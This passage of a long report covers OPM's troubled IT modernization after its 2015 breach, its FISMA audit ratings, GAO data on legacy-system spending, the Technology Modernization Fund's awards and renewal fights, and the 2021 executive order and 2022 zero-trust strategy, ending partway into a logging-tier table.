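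To fund the project, OPM had planned to draw on its revolving fund, which earned most of its revenue from background investigations. The government then decided to create a new bureau for those investigations within OPM and to make the Defense Department responsible for the bureau's computer systems. Those systems would no longer move to the Shell, so a large part of the project's expected funding would probably not be available.

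OPM could hardly have foreseen this decision in 2014, and it should have lowered the project's cost by removing some of OPM's oldest programs. But the project would have been less vulnerable to the loss of one line of business if it had had its own appropriation.

Lisa Schlosser, OPM's acting chief information officer, accepted both of Vint's recommendations. She promised to compare the Shell with other options for each major system, such as improving the system in place or moving it to a commercial or government cloud. She also promised to estimate costs system by system, using a method that scored each application on how urgently it needed modernizing and how hard that would be. OPM had planned less than two years earlier to move everything into the Shell, but it would now examine whether to keep the Shell's own data centers. Vint advised the agency to ignore what it had already spent when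 making these choices.

### The cost of running two environments

Vint warned that maintenance could eventually take the project's whole budget, because both environments would cost more to keep working and secure as they aged. In a hypothetical example, the budget is fixed at 100 a year. Maintaining the two environments takes 75 in the first year, in line with OPM's business case, and that cost rises by an assumed 8 percent a year.

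| Year | Maintenance | Left for migration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 94.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 102.0 | Nothing |

By the fourth year almost nothing is left for migration, and in the fifth, maintenance alone exceeds the budget. The agency spends a total of 62 on migration, while a plan that assumed constant maintenance costs would have allotted 100 over the first four years.

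The example leaves out the savings from retiring old systems. Maintenance would stay at 75 in the second year only if the 25 spent on migration in the first saved 6 a year, or 24 cents per dollar. Savings that large are unlikely to come early. A mainframe with half its programs gone still needs electricity, software licenses, security patches and people who understand it, so most of the savings come once the last program is gone. An agency that spreads its migration budget thinly over many systems may therefore pay for both the old and new environments for years.

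In 2016, OPM was considering physically moving the old systems into the new data centers but keeping them separate from the Shell. This would have saved money on buildings and equipment rooms, but Vint pointed out that OPM would still have had to maintain two sets of security controls.

### What became of the project

On 9 May 2016, nine days before Vint issued his report, Imperatis's employees did not come to work. The company cited "financial distress", and OPM terminated the contract for nonperformance and default, according to Nextgov's *Contractor Working on OPM's Cyber Upgrades Suddenly Quits, Citing 'Financial Distress'*. OPM's spokesman expected very little effect on current operations and said the agency had planned for the work to end in June. He may have been right about daily operations, but OPM now had to manage without the knowledge Imperatis had gained while building the Shell,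 which Cobert had cited to defend the company's role in the later phases.

OPM originally scheduled the Migration phase to end by mid-2017. MeriTalk reported that the inspector general's office still listed IT modernization among OPM's top challenges for fiscal 2021, and that the agency's technology leaders were only preparing to carry out a modernization plan. In *Top Management Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the office again described a need to fund and modernize legacy systems, in this case those for retirement claims. Ten years after McFarland's alert, OPM had not reached its goal of an infrastructure without legacy applications.

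OPM has made some progress. Since 2 June 2025, it has required federal employees to apply for retirement online, replacing a cumbersome paper process. It is less clear how much still runs on mainframes. The inspector general's 2025 discussion of technology at OPM does not mention them, and an online form can still pass its data to an old program.

OPM has also begun another long period of running new and old systems at the same time. In November 2024, it opened enrollment in a separate health insurance program for about 1.7 million postal workers, retirees and family members, using a new central enrollment system. It hopes to use the same system later for about 6.5 million other people in the federal health program. OPM built only a minimum version for the first year, with further development to follow. By its own analysis, it needed 11 people to support the program's infrastructure, but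 it had three in July 2025.

After the first enrollment season, OPM had to reconcile more than 60,000 enrollments. It fixed the individual records but not the cause, because development had slowed. The agency says it has since reassigned staff and money to the program. By November 2025, the auditors had not received evidence of this.

### OPM's FISMA ratings since 2015

Auditors reviewed OPM's security every year during the long rebuilding. For fiscal 2015, they dropped their earlier finding about how OPM organized security, because it had reorganized its chief information officer's office, but lapsed authorizations remained a material weakness. Five years later, OPM was still working on standard settings for its systems and had not met the requirements for contingency planning (how an agency restores its systems after a failure), according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM IG Issues Report on FY 2020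 FISMA Compliance Efforts*.

OPM then improved, cutting the number of IT audit recommendations open for more than six months from 264 in September 2022 to 131 in September 2024. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2024) placed the agency at level 3. That year OPM also satisfied a 2008 recommendation to test every system's contingency plan annually. A year later, the auditors found six overdue tests, two of them for high-value assets, and made the recommendation again.

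For fiscal 2025, OPM fell to level 2, with an overall score of 2.49, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025). The metrics had changed to include a tenth domain, cybersecurity governance, and a new set of supplemental metrics. The auditors averaged the metrics in each domain, then the domains in each of six broader functions, and finally the functions. They placed two functions that scored exactly 2.5 at level 3, so the cutoff for level 3 appears to have been 2.5, which OPM missed by about a hundredth of a point.

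Any one of three changes would have kept OPM at level 3, according to a recalculation from the auditors' scores. OPM would have scored 2.58 without the governance domain, 2.55 without the new metric on data inventories, or 2.51 with one more point for its configuration settings.

The changed metrics do not explain why OPM also did worse on the older ones. Its average on the core metrics fell from 3.04 to 2.66. That would still have been level 3, so it took the supplemental metrics, with an average of 1.67, to push the agency below the boundary. Matching the 20 core metrics across the two years shows that OPM's score rose on three, stayed the same on ten and fell on seven:

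| Core metric | 2024 | 2025 | What the auditors found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure configuration settings | 3 | 1 | No documented settings for two systems |
| Preventing data theft | 4 | 2 | Several systems did not send logs to the central analysis tool |
| Detecting incidents | 4 | 2 | 19 of 55 systems fell short of the basic logging standard |
| Software inventory | 2 | 1 | OPM had canceled its software registry project |
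| Data protection | 3 | 2 | Three systems had weaknesses in encrypting data in transit |
| Monitoring strategy | 3 | 2 | OPM was tracking 208 weaknesses, although more than 740 controls fell short |
| Continuing security assessments | 3 | 2 | No procedures for monitoring cloud systems |

Some of these grades look harsh. OPM dropped two levels on configuration settings because of two systems, and it complained that the auditors had penalized it twice for its logging problems. The auditors replied that recording the right events and sending the records to a central tool are separate requirements. The requirements are separate, but OPM was addressing both in a single phased plan, and together they account for four of the ten points it lost on these seven metrics.

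The finding on logs is the most troubling, because missing records had already hampered the investigation of the breach. OMB had told agencies to meet the basic logging standard by August 2022, but three years later a third of the OPM systems the auditors examined still did not meet it. OPM said it was already collecting logs from its high-value assets and financial systems and would add the rest by the end of fiscal 2026.

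OPM had largely fixed other weaknesses from 2014. By 2025 the auditors found that ordinary users and administrators consistently used strong multi-factor login, and they rated OPM's hardware inventory at level 3. OPM achieved both without completing the Migration phase, which supports McFarland's view that the most urgent fixes did not have to wait for a new infrastructure.

### Fewer people to do the work

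The auditors did their fieldwork for the 2025 rating between December 2024 and August 2025, while OPM was rapidly losing staff. In its report on management challenges, the OPM Office of the Inspector General wrote that the staff cuts "may have contributed" to the lower score. The official who had coordinated OPM's responses to IT audits had left or moved to other work, and nobody had taken over the job. OPM repeatedly asked for more time to supply information or supplied it late.

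The staff cuts may have lowered OPM's score by weakening its security. They may also have made it harder for OPM to prove what it had done, and auditors do not give credit for work they cannot verify. OPM said, for example, that it tracked all its software by hand and would send the auditors the list. Better paperwork would not have fixed everything, because 19 systems did not meet the logging standard.

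OPM kept losing staff after the audit. It lost more than 1,000 workers, or 35 percent of its staff, between the end of December 2024 and March 2026, according to a GAO analysis covered by HR Dive. GAO warned that these losses had reduced institutional knowledge and could worsen existing skills shortages. OPM director Scott Kupor has said the agency may have made some mistakes and may need to rehire some people. In October 2026, the inspector general's office also named staffing losses as a top challenge for fiscal 2027, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026).

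No FISMA rating for fiscal 2026 appears to have come out by early December. In June 2026, the OPM Office of the Inspector General (2026) published an audit of FOIAXpress, the system OPM uses for public records requests. OPM classifies it as a major system of moderate risk, but nobody had audited its security controls before.

OPM now hopes technology will make up for some of the missing staff. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, it proposed AI tools and modernized IT systems for offices with fewer people, GAO found. Until those systems are ready, the remaining staff will have to keep the old ones running while helping build the replacements.

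## What spending records show about replacing old federal systems

Many agencies besides OPM pay to keep old systems running while they build new ones. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies report that about 80 percent of that goes to running and maintaining existing systems. The Technology Modernization Fund pays the upfront costs of some replacements.

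### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

OMB tells agencies to sort the cost of each IT investment into two categories. *Operations and maintenance* covers running a system already in service, and *development, modernization, and enhancement* covers building a new system or substantially improving an existing one. GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016) added up the costs that 26 agencies reported for fiscal 2015. Operations and maintenance made up about $61 billion of the more than $80 billion total, or just over three-quarters.

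By 2019 the share was about 80 percent of more than $90 billion, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019). GAO has used the 80 percent figure since then, often with a qualification. *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025), also from GAO, says the government "reportedly" spends that share, and GAO cited that report when it used the figure again in July 2026. The figure is best read as a rough summary of what agencies have reported over several years.

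Federal IT spending totals for 2015 are incomplete. They left out the Defense Department's classified systems and 58 independent agencies, including the CIA. Agencies also disagreed about what counted as an IT investment, and some excluded research systems.

Operations and maintenance covers far more than old computers. The largest item in 2015, at $4.4 billion, was the federal share of the states' Medicaid systems, which HHS said it did not manage. A new system also counts once it goes into service. Some of the confusion comes from GAO, which in 2016 used "legacy" for any system in steady operation but now uses it for outdated or obsolete ones. Anyone who applies the newer meaning to the older figure will conclude that obsolete machines consume most of the budget. GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), a podcast, describes the 80 percent more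 carefully, as spending on all existing IT, including legacy systems. The two budget categories cannot show how much of that spending goes to legacy systems.

The share of federal IT spending that went to operations and maintenance rose from 68 percent in fiscal 2010 to a planned 77 percent in fiscal 2017, while annual spending on development fell by $7.3 billion. Agency officials told GAO that systems in old programming languages were costing more to maintain, and the State Department also cited the cost of meeting security requirements. But agencies had also finished building some major systems, which moved their spending from development to maintenance, and had become better at classifying maintenance spending correctly.

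OPM's maintenance share, by contrast, fell by 16 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, the largest drop at any of the 26 agencies. OPM was building the Shell by 2015, so a falling share can reflect either a troubled construction project or successful modernization.

### The systems most in need of replacement

In 2019, GAO also listed the ten critical legacy systems that most needed modernizing. Agencies had finished replacing or modernizing three of them by February 2025, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). Those three belonged to the Small Business Administration, OPM and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems*. Agencies planned to finish four of the other seven within a few years and two in five years or more. The last had no completion date.

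For a new list in July 2025, GAO asked 24 large agencies to name the three legacy systems that most needed modernizing. It scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes, including age, security risk and operating cost, and selected the 11 with the highest scores. GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons. A complete modernization plan had to include milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system.

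| Agency | Age of system in years | Modernization plan |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | None |
| Treasury | 59 | Incomplete |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Incomplete |
| Treasury | 51 | Incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | Complete, to finish in December 2028 |
| Agriculture | 41 | Incomplete, to finish in 2031 |
| Transportation | 31 | Incomplete, to finish in 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | Incomplete |
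| Homeland Security | 30 | Complete, to finish in September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | None |
| Interior | 23 | Complete, to finish in August 2027 |

A system's age is only a rough guide to its risk. The Defense system was the oldest but still had supported hardware and software, while Interior's was the youngest and did not. Seven of the 11 systems had known security weaknesses. The Environmental Protection Agency cannot fix its system's weaknesses without modernizing it, which supports Scott's 2015 testimony that some old systems could not accommodate newer protections.

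Agencies had begun modernizing seven of the eight systems that lacked a complete plan, much as OPM had started on the Shell before it knew what it would have to move. GAO had flagged four of the 11 systems in its 2019 review. Agencies nominated the candidates themselves, so the list may miss systems that are just as bad, and GAO expects that there are more. By 2025, nearly a decade after GAO recommended it, OMB had not directed agencies to identify the systems they needed to modernize. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring plans by law, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

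The Individual Master File, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS)'s central record of individual taxpayers' accounts, shows how long a replacement can take. In 2016 it was about 56 years old, and the Treasury Department had only general plans to replace it. The IRS now expects to retire it in 2028, according to GovCon Wire, and requested $728 million for fiscal 2027 to modernize its business systems. That is about 70 percent of what the Technology Modernization Fund awarded to all its unclassified projects in its first seven years.

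### How the Technology Modernization Fund works

Agencies normally receive their money one year at a time, which suits maintenance better than a project that costs a lot for three years and saves money later. Congress therefore set up the fund, through the Modernizing Government Technology Act of December 2017. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, runs it under OMB's guidance. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) and the Congressional Budget Office's analysis of a bill to renew the fund describe the process:

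1. An agency submits a proposal with an estimate of the project's cost and of any savings. Its chief financial officer's staff must agree with the estimates.
2. The Technology Modernization Board reviews the proposal. The board has seven voting members, with the federal chief information officer in the chair. It considers which security and operational risks the project would address, how much of the government would benefit and how likely the project is to succeed.
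3. If the board approves, GSA and the agency sign an agreement on how the agency will use the money and repay it.
4. GSA transfers the money over three to five years. The agency has to meet agreed benchmarks before it receives more.
5. The agency repays the fund out of its annual appropriation. Under the rules of 2018, it had to start within a year of the first transfer and finish within five years, unless OMB approved other terms.

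Paying in installments limits how much the fund can lose on a failing project. Repayment also protects the fund, but it can leave an agency short of money even when its project works. Suppose an agency receives $10 million to replace an old system and repays $2 million a year for five years. If the new system costs $1.5 million a year less to run, the agency has to find the other $0.5 million elsewhere in its budget each year, or $2.5 million in total. After that it keeps the whole $1.5 million a year and recovers the $2.5 million in another 20 months.

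This example assumes the savings start immediately. In practice, an agency may have to run both systems for a while, and the 2018 rules required repayment whether or not the project had saved anything. The table shows how the agency fares if its savings start two years late, and if it has to repay only half of the award.

| Share repaid | Savings begin | Repaid over five years | Saved over five years | Agency's balance |
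|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Year 1 | $10 million | $7.5 million | –$2.5 million |
| All | Year 3 | $10 million | $4.5 million | –$5.5 million |
| Half | Year 1 | $5 million | $7.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| Half | Year 3 | $5 million | $4.5 million | –$0.5 million |

A security project that saves no money is even harder to finance this way. If the agency had to repay the full amount, it would have to cut $10 million from its other spending, so the fund would have given it time to pay but no extra money.

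### The extra billion and the easier terms

Congress put $175 million into the Technology Modernization Fund through regular appropriations for fiscal 2018 through 2021. In March 2021 the American Rescue Plan Act added $1 billion, of which Congress took back $100 million in fiscal 2024.

The repayment terms also changed. After the 2021 law, GSA stopped charging new recipients a fee. In July 2022, GAO ruled that OMB and GSA could accept less than full repayment. In February 2024, GSA set a minimum repayment of 50 percent for new awards, with exceptions, which suggests that some earlier recipients had agreed to repay less than half. In May 2025, GSA went back to prioritizing full repayment, although it may still accept less for urgent cybersecurity and modernization problems.

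According to the project list in GAO's audit, the fund awarded about $75 million to 11 unclassified projects that agencies started between June 2018 and March 2021. It awarded about $950 million to another 57 that they started between September 2021 and June 2025.

The extra billion made this growth possible, but it does not explain the slow start. The fund had $175 million to award before the new law, and the first 11 projects used less than half of it. Even if all $52 million of the fund's classified awards dated from those years, a substantial sum would have remained. Having to repay the full amount probably discouraged some agencies, as the example suggests, though the board may also have rejected weak proposals.

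### Awards for zero trust

Six of the 68 unclassified projects on GAO's list have "zero trust" in their names. Together they received about $90 million, or 9 percent of the total.

| Recipient | Award | Start | Status in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | $29.8 million | September 2021 | Active |
| Department of Education | $20.0 million | September 2021 | Active |
| HHS inspector general | $18.0 million | April 2023 | Active |
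| OPM | $9.9 million | September 2021 | Active |
| US Agency for Global Media | $6.2 million | February 2023 | Active |
| US Agency for International Development | $5.7 million | August 2022 | Canceled |

Other awards contributed to zero trust under different names. The largest of all, $187 million, went to Login.gov, GSA's sign-in service for many agencies' public websites. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received two awards totaling $34.6 million to manage its users' identities and access.

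The Agency for International Development's project is the only completed project of any kind that GAO found to have fully met its savings target. The agency expected to save $135,299 and saved $137,000, about 2 percent of the award. It canceled the project in February 2025, after reaching the target, and by July the agency had stopped administering its programs.

Savings are a poor measure of a project meant to limit how far an intruder can get. GAO notes that 37 of the fund's projects expected no savings and had other aims, such as reducing security risks. GAO did not audit whether they achieved those aims, so a project's success or failure in its report does not show whether the project improved security.

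By June 2025, the project funded by OPM's $9.9 million award had been running for nearly four years, longer than OMB had given agencies to meet its zero-trust goals, and had not reported any savings. GAO's records do not connect the award with either OPM's stronger logins or its incomplete logging. The award was less than OPM was spending every five months in 2016 to maintain the Shell.

OPM has received two other awards. It canceled a $6 million project to modernize its website. An $18.3 million project to modernize its retirement systems started in December 2024 and is supposed to save $60.2 million.

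### What the fund has saved

By June 2025, 11 projects backed by the Technology Modernization Fund had saved a total of $13.5 million, according to GAO, or about 1.3 percent of the $1.03 billion awarded. GSA's office for administering the fund had cost about $21.2 million through December 2024, more than the projects had saved. In all, 24 projects expected to save $1.06 billion. GAO did not find the low savings so far surprising, because 98 percent of the expected savings belong to projects that will not finish saving until fiscal 2027 or later.

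That forecast depends heavily on a few projects. The Department of Agriculture expects a $64 million upgrade of its networks to save $579 million, more than half of the total. The upgrade had saved $4 million by June 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs expected to save $210 million from a new identity system, but in June 2026 its officials reduced their estimate to $35 million because they had left out the cost of identity-verification licenses that the department would keep paying for. This correction alone lowers the forecast for all 24 projects to about $885 million.

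Completed projects offer some evidence of how reliable such estimates are. GAO checked six that were expected to save money, and two had met their savings targets or were on track to do so. If the Department of Labor's project stays on track until 2029, the six will have saved about $11.4 million of an expected $62.2 million, or 18 percent. Most of the shortfall comes from HUD, which used a $13.9 million award to move its applications from a Unisys mainframe to the cloud. HUD expected to save $48.2 million but saved nothing because the migration and transition cost more than planned. The other five projects would reach 81 percent of their combined target.

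Most of the savings estimates were somewhat optimistic, and the one for HUD's mainframe was completely wrong. Six projects are too few to predict how the rest will turn out, but the overall forecast depends so heavily on Agriculture's network that a bad estimate there could invalidate it. HUD did still move off its mainframe, and if the old system was risky enough, the project may have been worth its cost without saving any money.

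The recorded savings have fallen. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2023) reported $14.8 million from eight projects, while the audit published in 2026 found $13.5 million from 11. HUD's conclusion that it had saved nothing may account for some of the difference.

Jessie Posilkin, acting director of the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), said in August 2026 that its projects had saved 378 million hours and returned $12 billion in fiscal 2024 alone, according to Will's *TMF wants to ‘experiment’ with its own AI model* (2026). The $12 billion is almost 900 times the savings GAO recorded over seven years.

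The two figures measure different things. GAO counts cost savings, which OMB defines as spending below what was otherwise projected. GSA also wants to count cost avoidance, meaning steps taken now that will reduce costs later, and benefits such as saved time. In its reply to the audit, GSA argued that leaving out cost avoidance understates the benefit. GAO agreed that including it would produce a higher figure, but the law requires GAO to report on savings.

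Time savings may account for much of the difference. If the fund valued each of the 378 million hours at about $32, they would come to $12 billion. GSA has described them as hours saved for Americans. A shorter wait for a benefit helps the person waiting, but it gives the agency no money to repay the fund. GAO's figure is therefore more useful for judging whether the fund can sustain itself.

Agencies have at least awarded the fund's money more competitively than OPM did when it hired Imperatis without other bids. Between March 2023 and June 2025, they awarded 154 of 177 contract actions competitively, covering 96 percent of the money. GAO found that they had documented an authorized exception for each of the other 23. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for instance, kept its existing contractors because they knew its complex legacy systems.

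### The lapse of December 2025 and what followed

The fund's authority to make new awards expired on 12 December 2025. Supporters had tried to renew it through the annual defense policy bill, but negotiators dropped the renewal. The lapse froze nearly $200 million, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Impending TMF Sunset Redirects Federal Modernization Trajectories*. GSA could still manage existing projects.

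Some people in the industry blamed congressional procedure, including a 43-day government shutdown that had delayed other business, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. But the fund also had opponents. Representative Nancy Mace had introduced renewal bills in three successive Congresses, and they failed in the Senate, at times after objections from appropriators, the lawmakers who write the annual spending bills.

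In January 2026 Congress extended the authority to 30 September in a larger spending package. The House passed a temporary funding bill in July that left the fund out, and the Senate passed one in August that kept it going until 11 December, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Technology Modernization Fund Awaits Congress’ Next Move*. The Senate's version became law on 2 September, as Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*.

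Will's *New TMF investments* (2026) describes four new awards, worth $83.4 million, that the fund's website listed on 30 September. The largest, $52.3 million, will replace the payroll system at the Department of Agriculture's National Finance Center. The fund calls the system high-risk and warns that a failure could delay pay and benefits for hundreds of thousands of federal employees. Few programmers still know its aging code. The replacement will build on OPM's plan for new personnel systems across the government, so it will depend partly on OPM, which has had great trouble replacing its own. An earlier payroll project, for which GSA received $7.3 million from the fund, was canceled.

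The other three awards add AI tools at the State Department, combine ten environmental review systems at Agriculture and help the Transportation Department sort complaints about airlines. They may well improve services, but only the payroll project is mainly meant to replace a high-risk legacy system.

Negotiators ended the first weekend of December without a government funding deal, according to Cohen's *BGOV Budget* (2026), a newsletter dated 7 December. The fund's authority to make new awards will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

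### The arguments over renewal

The proposed Modernizing Government Technology Reform Act would renew the fund through the end of 2032. In *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, supports it as a bipartisan measure. Posilkin mainly argues that agencies with urgent needs cannot wait for the normal budget and purchasing cycles. OPM's experience supports this, since it had to collect most of the initial cost of its new infrastructure from its own program offices. A longer renewal would also let agencies prepare proposals without wondering whether the fund will still exist when the board reads them.

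The bill authorizes no new appropriations, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would increase federal spending by $300 million through 2036. CBO expected the fund to have about $200 million unawarded at the end of fiscal 2026. Agencies owed the fund another $190 million, but CBO expected them to repay only $100 million because GSA has not fully recovered all its past awards. If the fund's authority expired, most of this money would stay unspent, so a law letting agencies spend it counts as increasing federal spending.

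That is a real budget cost, but Congress has already appropriated the money. The estimate is also somewhat out of date. CBO assumed the fund would award about $40 million more before the end of the fiscal year, but the four projects announced on 30 September received about twice that.

The weak repayments are a better objection to the fund. Posilkin has pointed out that agencies have repaid money and the fund has put it into new projects, as its designers intended. But CBO expected agencies to repay only a little over half of the outstanding amount. At that rate, the fund will shrink with each round unless Congress keeps adding to it. Stricter repayment terms would bring more money back but discourage security projects, which rarely save enough to pay for themselves.

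Appropriators may also be resisting because the fund can spend its balance without a new appropriation, which reduces their control over agencies' budgets. The Trump administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would have reduced that control further by letting GSA, with OMB's approval, move other agencies' expired and unspent money into the fund. Disagreements over how to finance the fund slowed the renewal in 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research.

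Agencies will have to pay for most replacements from their regular budgets, whatever Congress decides about renewal. CBO expected renewal to release about $50 million a year through 2031, or roughly $1 for every $2,000 the government spends on information technology.

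## What the 2021 order and the 2022 zero-trust strategy required

The White House tightened the security rules for federal systems after another large intrusion came to light in December 2020. Hackers had inserted malicious code into Orion, a network-management program, while the Texas company SolarWinds was building an update to it. Thousands of customers, including federal agencies, installed the update, which gave the hackers a way into their networks. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

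At OPM, the intruder X2 had used a contractor's login. The SolarWinds hackers got in without one because their victims trusted the supplier and installed the code themselves. A smart-card requirement would not have prevented that initial entry. But the hackers still had to move from the Orion server to something worth stealing, and agencies could trace those movements only if they had kept good records.

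President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Biden, 2021), on 12 May 2021. The order created a Cyber Safety Review Board and assigned it the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, as its first case. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), a memo from OMB's acting director, cited the attack when setting new rules on logs, the records that computers keep of what happens on them. *Software De-Simplified*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also traces the government's later security form for software suppliers to the attack.

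The order's login and zero-trust requirements had older origins. OMB had wanted smart-card logins on every system by fiscal 2012, and the House committee had recommended zero trust in 2016. SolarWinds therefore explains these requirements less well than it explains the order's timing and its sections on software and logs.

### The main duties in Executive Order 14028

| Duty | Due | What agencies had to do |
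|---|---|---|
| Zero-trust plan | 11 July 2021 (60 days) | List the steps already taken and those with the most immediate effect on security, with a schedule |
| Data review | 10 August 2021 (90 days) | Identify their most sensitive unclassified data and suitable ways to store it |
| Multifactor login and encryption | 8 November 2021 (180 days) | Adopt both, and encrypt data in storage as well as in transit |
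| Endpoint detection | Date left to OMB | Install software on individual machines that spots and helps contain attacks |
| Logging | Dates left to OMB | Keep records of activity and give them to CISA and the FBI on request |
| Software purchasing | In stages, after NIST guidance | Buy from suppliers that follow secure development practices |

Biden's 2021 order set a deadline for agencies to adopt multifactor login and encryption, but no penalty for missing it. An agency that could not meet the deadline had to send a written explanation to Homeland Security, OMB and the president's national security adviser, and report its progress every 60 days until it had finished.

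The order's section on software is its longest, and parts of it respond closely to the SolarWinds breach. It called for guidance on how suppliers should protect the environments where they build software, such as by separating and monitoring them. Suppliers would also attest that they followed secure practices and provide a *software bill of materials*, a list of a program's components. Such a list would probably not have exposed the malicious code in Orion, since SolarWinds did not know it was there. Agencies had to bring software they already owned into line with the new requirements or submit a plan for doing so.

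The order required CISA to check an agency's work after each incident, to increase confidence that the intruders were gone. This is a sensible precaution, but at OPM the government's own specialists were part of the team that missed X2.

### Deadlines in the zero-trust strategy

The 2021 order required agencies to write zero-trust plans but left the contents up to them. On 26 January 2022, OMB specified what the plans should contain in memorandum M-22-09, the federal zero-trust strategy, which follows the five pillars of CISA's model.

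| Due | Action |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2022 (30 days) | Name an official to lead the work |
| 27 March 2022 (60 days) | Submit a plan for fiscal 2022 through 2024 and a budget estimate for 2024; start reporting internet addresses outside .gov |
| 26 May 2022 (120 days) | Draw up initial categories of sensitive documents |
| September 2022 | Welcome reports of security flaws from the public |
| 26 January 2023 (one year) | Drop outdated password rules, offer the public phishing-resistant logins and open one internal system to the internet |
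| 30 September 2024 | Reach the strategy's goals in all five pillars |

An agency could do everything due in the first 60 days without changing any computers. Most of the difficult engineering was due only at the final deadline, so signs that an agency was falling behind might not have appeared until late.

### Identity

OMB told agencies to manage their staff's accounts centrally and to require multifactor login at each application instead of at the edge of the network. Staff, contractors and partners had to use a phishing-resistant method, such as the government's smart card. For routine access, agencies had to stop accepting one-time codes, text messages, voice calls and push notifications, because a convincing fake website can defeat them.

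This requirement bears most directly on the OPM breach, because it might have stopped X2's first login.

OMB told agencies to stop requiring special characters and regular password changes, which lead people to choose weaker passwords. Dropping these rules was much easier than updating programs that keep their own lists of usernames and passwords. An agency can place a gateway in front of such a program to check smart cards, but the program will still accept a password from anyone who bypasses the gateway. Another workaround is a tool that issues a temporary password for each session. OMB accepted such tools for highly privileged systems that are hard to modernize, but not as a general substitute for multifactor login.

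OMB was less consistent about checking devices. In the strategy's list of actions, it wrote that agencies "must consider" at least one fact about a user's device before granting access, but later it wrote only that their systems "should work to incorporate" one.

### Devices

Agencies must keep a complete inventory of their devices, using CISA's monitoring program, and install endpoint detection tools that meet CISA's technical requirements. These tools monitor what programs do on a machine. They are meant to detect an intruder who has already got in and is installing malware, as X1 did when it put keystroke recorders on the database administrators' workstations.

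Installing such a tool is routine on a modern laptop but may be impossible on older equipment. OMB conceded that mainframes might have no compatible tools and suggested that other zero-trust defenses might have to protect them, without specifying which. At OPM, that exception could have covered the mainframes that ran the background-investigation programs, but not the administrators' workstations.

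An inventory is easier to add, since software can scan a network for devices without altering them. Cloud services simplify the job further because they can automatically list what an agency is running. Keeping the inventory complete across many offices is difficult, and OPM had failed to do it.

### Networks

An intruder inside a network can read any unencrypted traffic that crosses it, including passwords. In 2015, OMB required encryption for public websites but exempted internal ones. The 2022 strategy ended that exemption and also required agencies to encrypt the lookups that computers make to find a website's address, wherever their systems could support it.

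OMB said that agencies had not yet required web browsers to use only encrypted connections to their .gov addresses, mainly because many internal sites did not support encryption. An agency can often encrypt an old web application's traffic by placing a newer server in front of it. Email was harder because OMB saw no clear way to guarantee encryption for messages to and from outsiders, so it asked CISA to study the options.

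Encryption also hides traffic from an agency's own security staff. They can install devices that decrypt and inspect it, but an intruder who takes over such a device or steals a master key can read all of it. OMB left agencies to weigh that risk and noted that they can learn a good deal from records of who connected to what.

The strategy was weakest on lateral movement, which is how intruders got from one contractor's login to 21.5 million background files. The remedy is to divide the network so that a break-in at one application does not open the others. OMB required agencies to submit a plan for this and "begin executing" it, but set no completion date. Dividing an old network is slow because staff must first find out which programs depend on each other, and a wrong guess can interrupt payments. OMB's caution was reasonable, but an agency could meet the 2024 deadline while much of its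 network was still open to an intruder.

### Applications and workloads

OMB told agencies to treat every application as if it were on the public internet. Agencies must run their own testing programs, hire outside specialists to look for flaws and let the public report them. Such testing should find problems like the fundamental flaws OPM discovered in e-QIP in 2015.

An agency can test an old application without rebuilding it, but may have to modernize the application before fixing the problems testers find, as at the Environmental Protection Agency.

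Each agency also had to pick one internal system of moderate sensitivity and make it fully usable over the internet, without the encrypted tunnel that remote staff normally use. An application that is safe on the open internet no longer depends on the network around it. To make the system safe, the agency had to add monitoring, protection against floods of traffic, and enforced access rules. OMB asked for only one such system and suggested practicing on a less sensitive one first, so the exercise served mainly to reveal obstacles.

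OMB also encouraged *immutable workloads*, in which staff never alter a running server. To install a patch, they build a new copy and switch to it. An intruder then gains less from stealing an administrator's login, because few people need access to the servers. This suits cloud services, but programs that technicians have adjusted by hand for decades would need extensive rebuilding first.

### Data

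OMB acknowledged that encrypting stored data does not stop a compromised program that has permission to decrypt it. Ozment had described much the same limit in 2015.

The 2022 strategy requires a separate system to log every attempt to decrypt data stored in a commercial cloud, so that a record survives even if intruders control the application. This rule detects theft but does not prevent it, and it does not cover an agency's own data centers, where OPM's stolen files were.

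Agencies also had to categorize sensitive documents and begin automating the response when someone shares them too widely. OMB advised them to start with simple methods, such as recognizing a standard template, and to have the software only report problems until they trusted it. Decades of email and stray copies of databases are harder to classify than documents written on a common template, and OMB considered the market for tools to do this immature.

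### The logging tiers

The data pillar also required agencies to follow memorandum M-21-31, which Young had issued on 27 August 2021. The memorandum ranked types of log by how useful they were for detecting threats, from criticality 0 (the most useful) to 3, and set four tiers of logging maturity.

| Tier | Due | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
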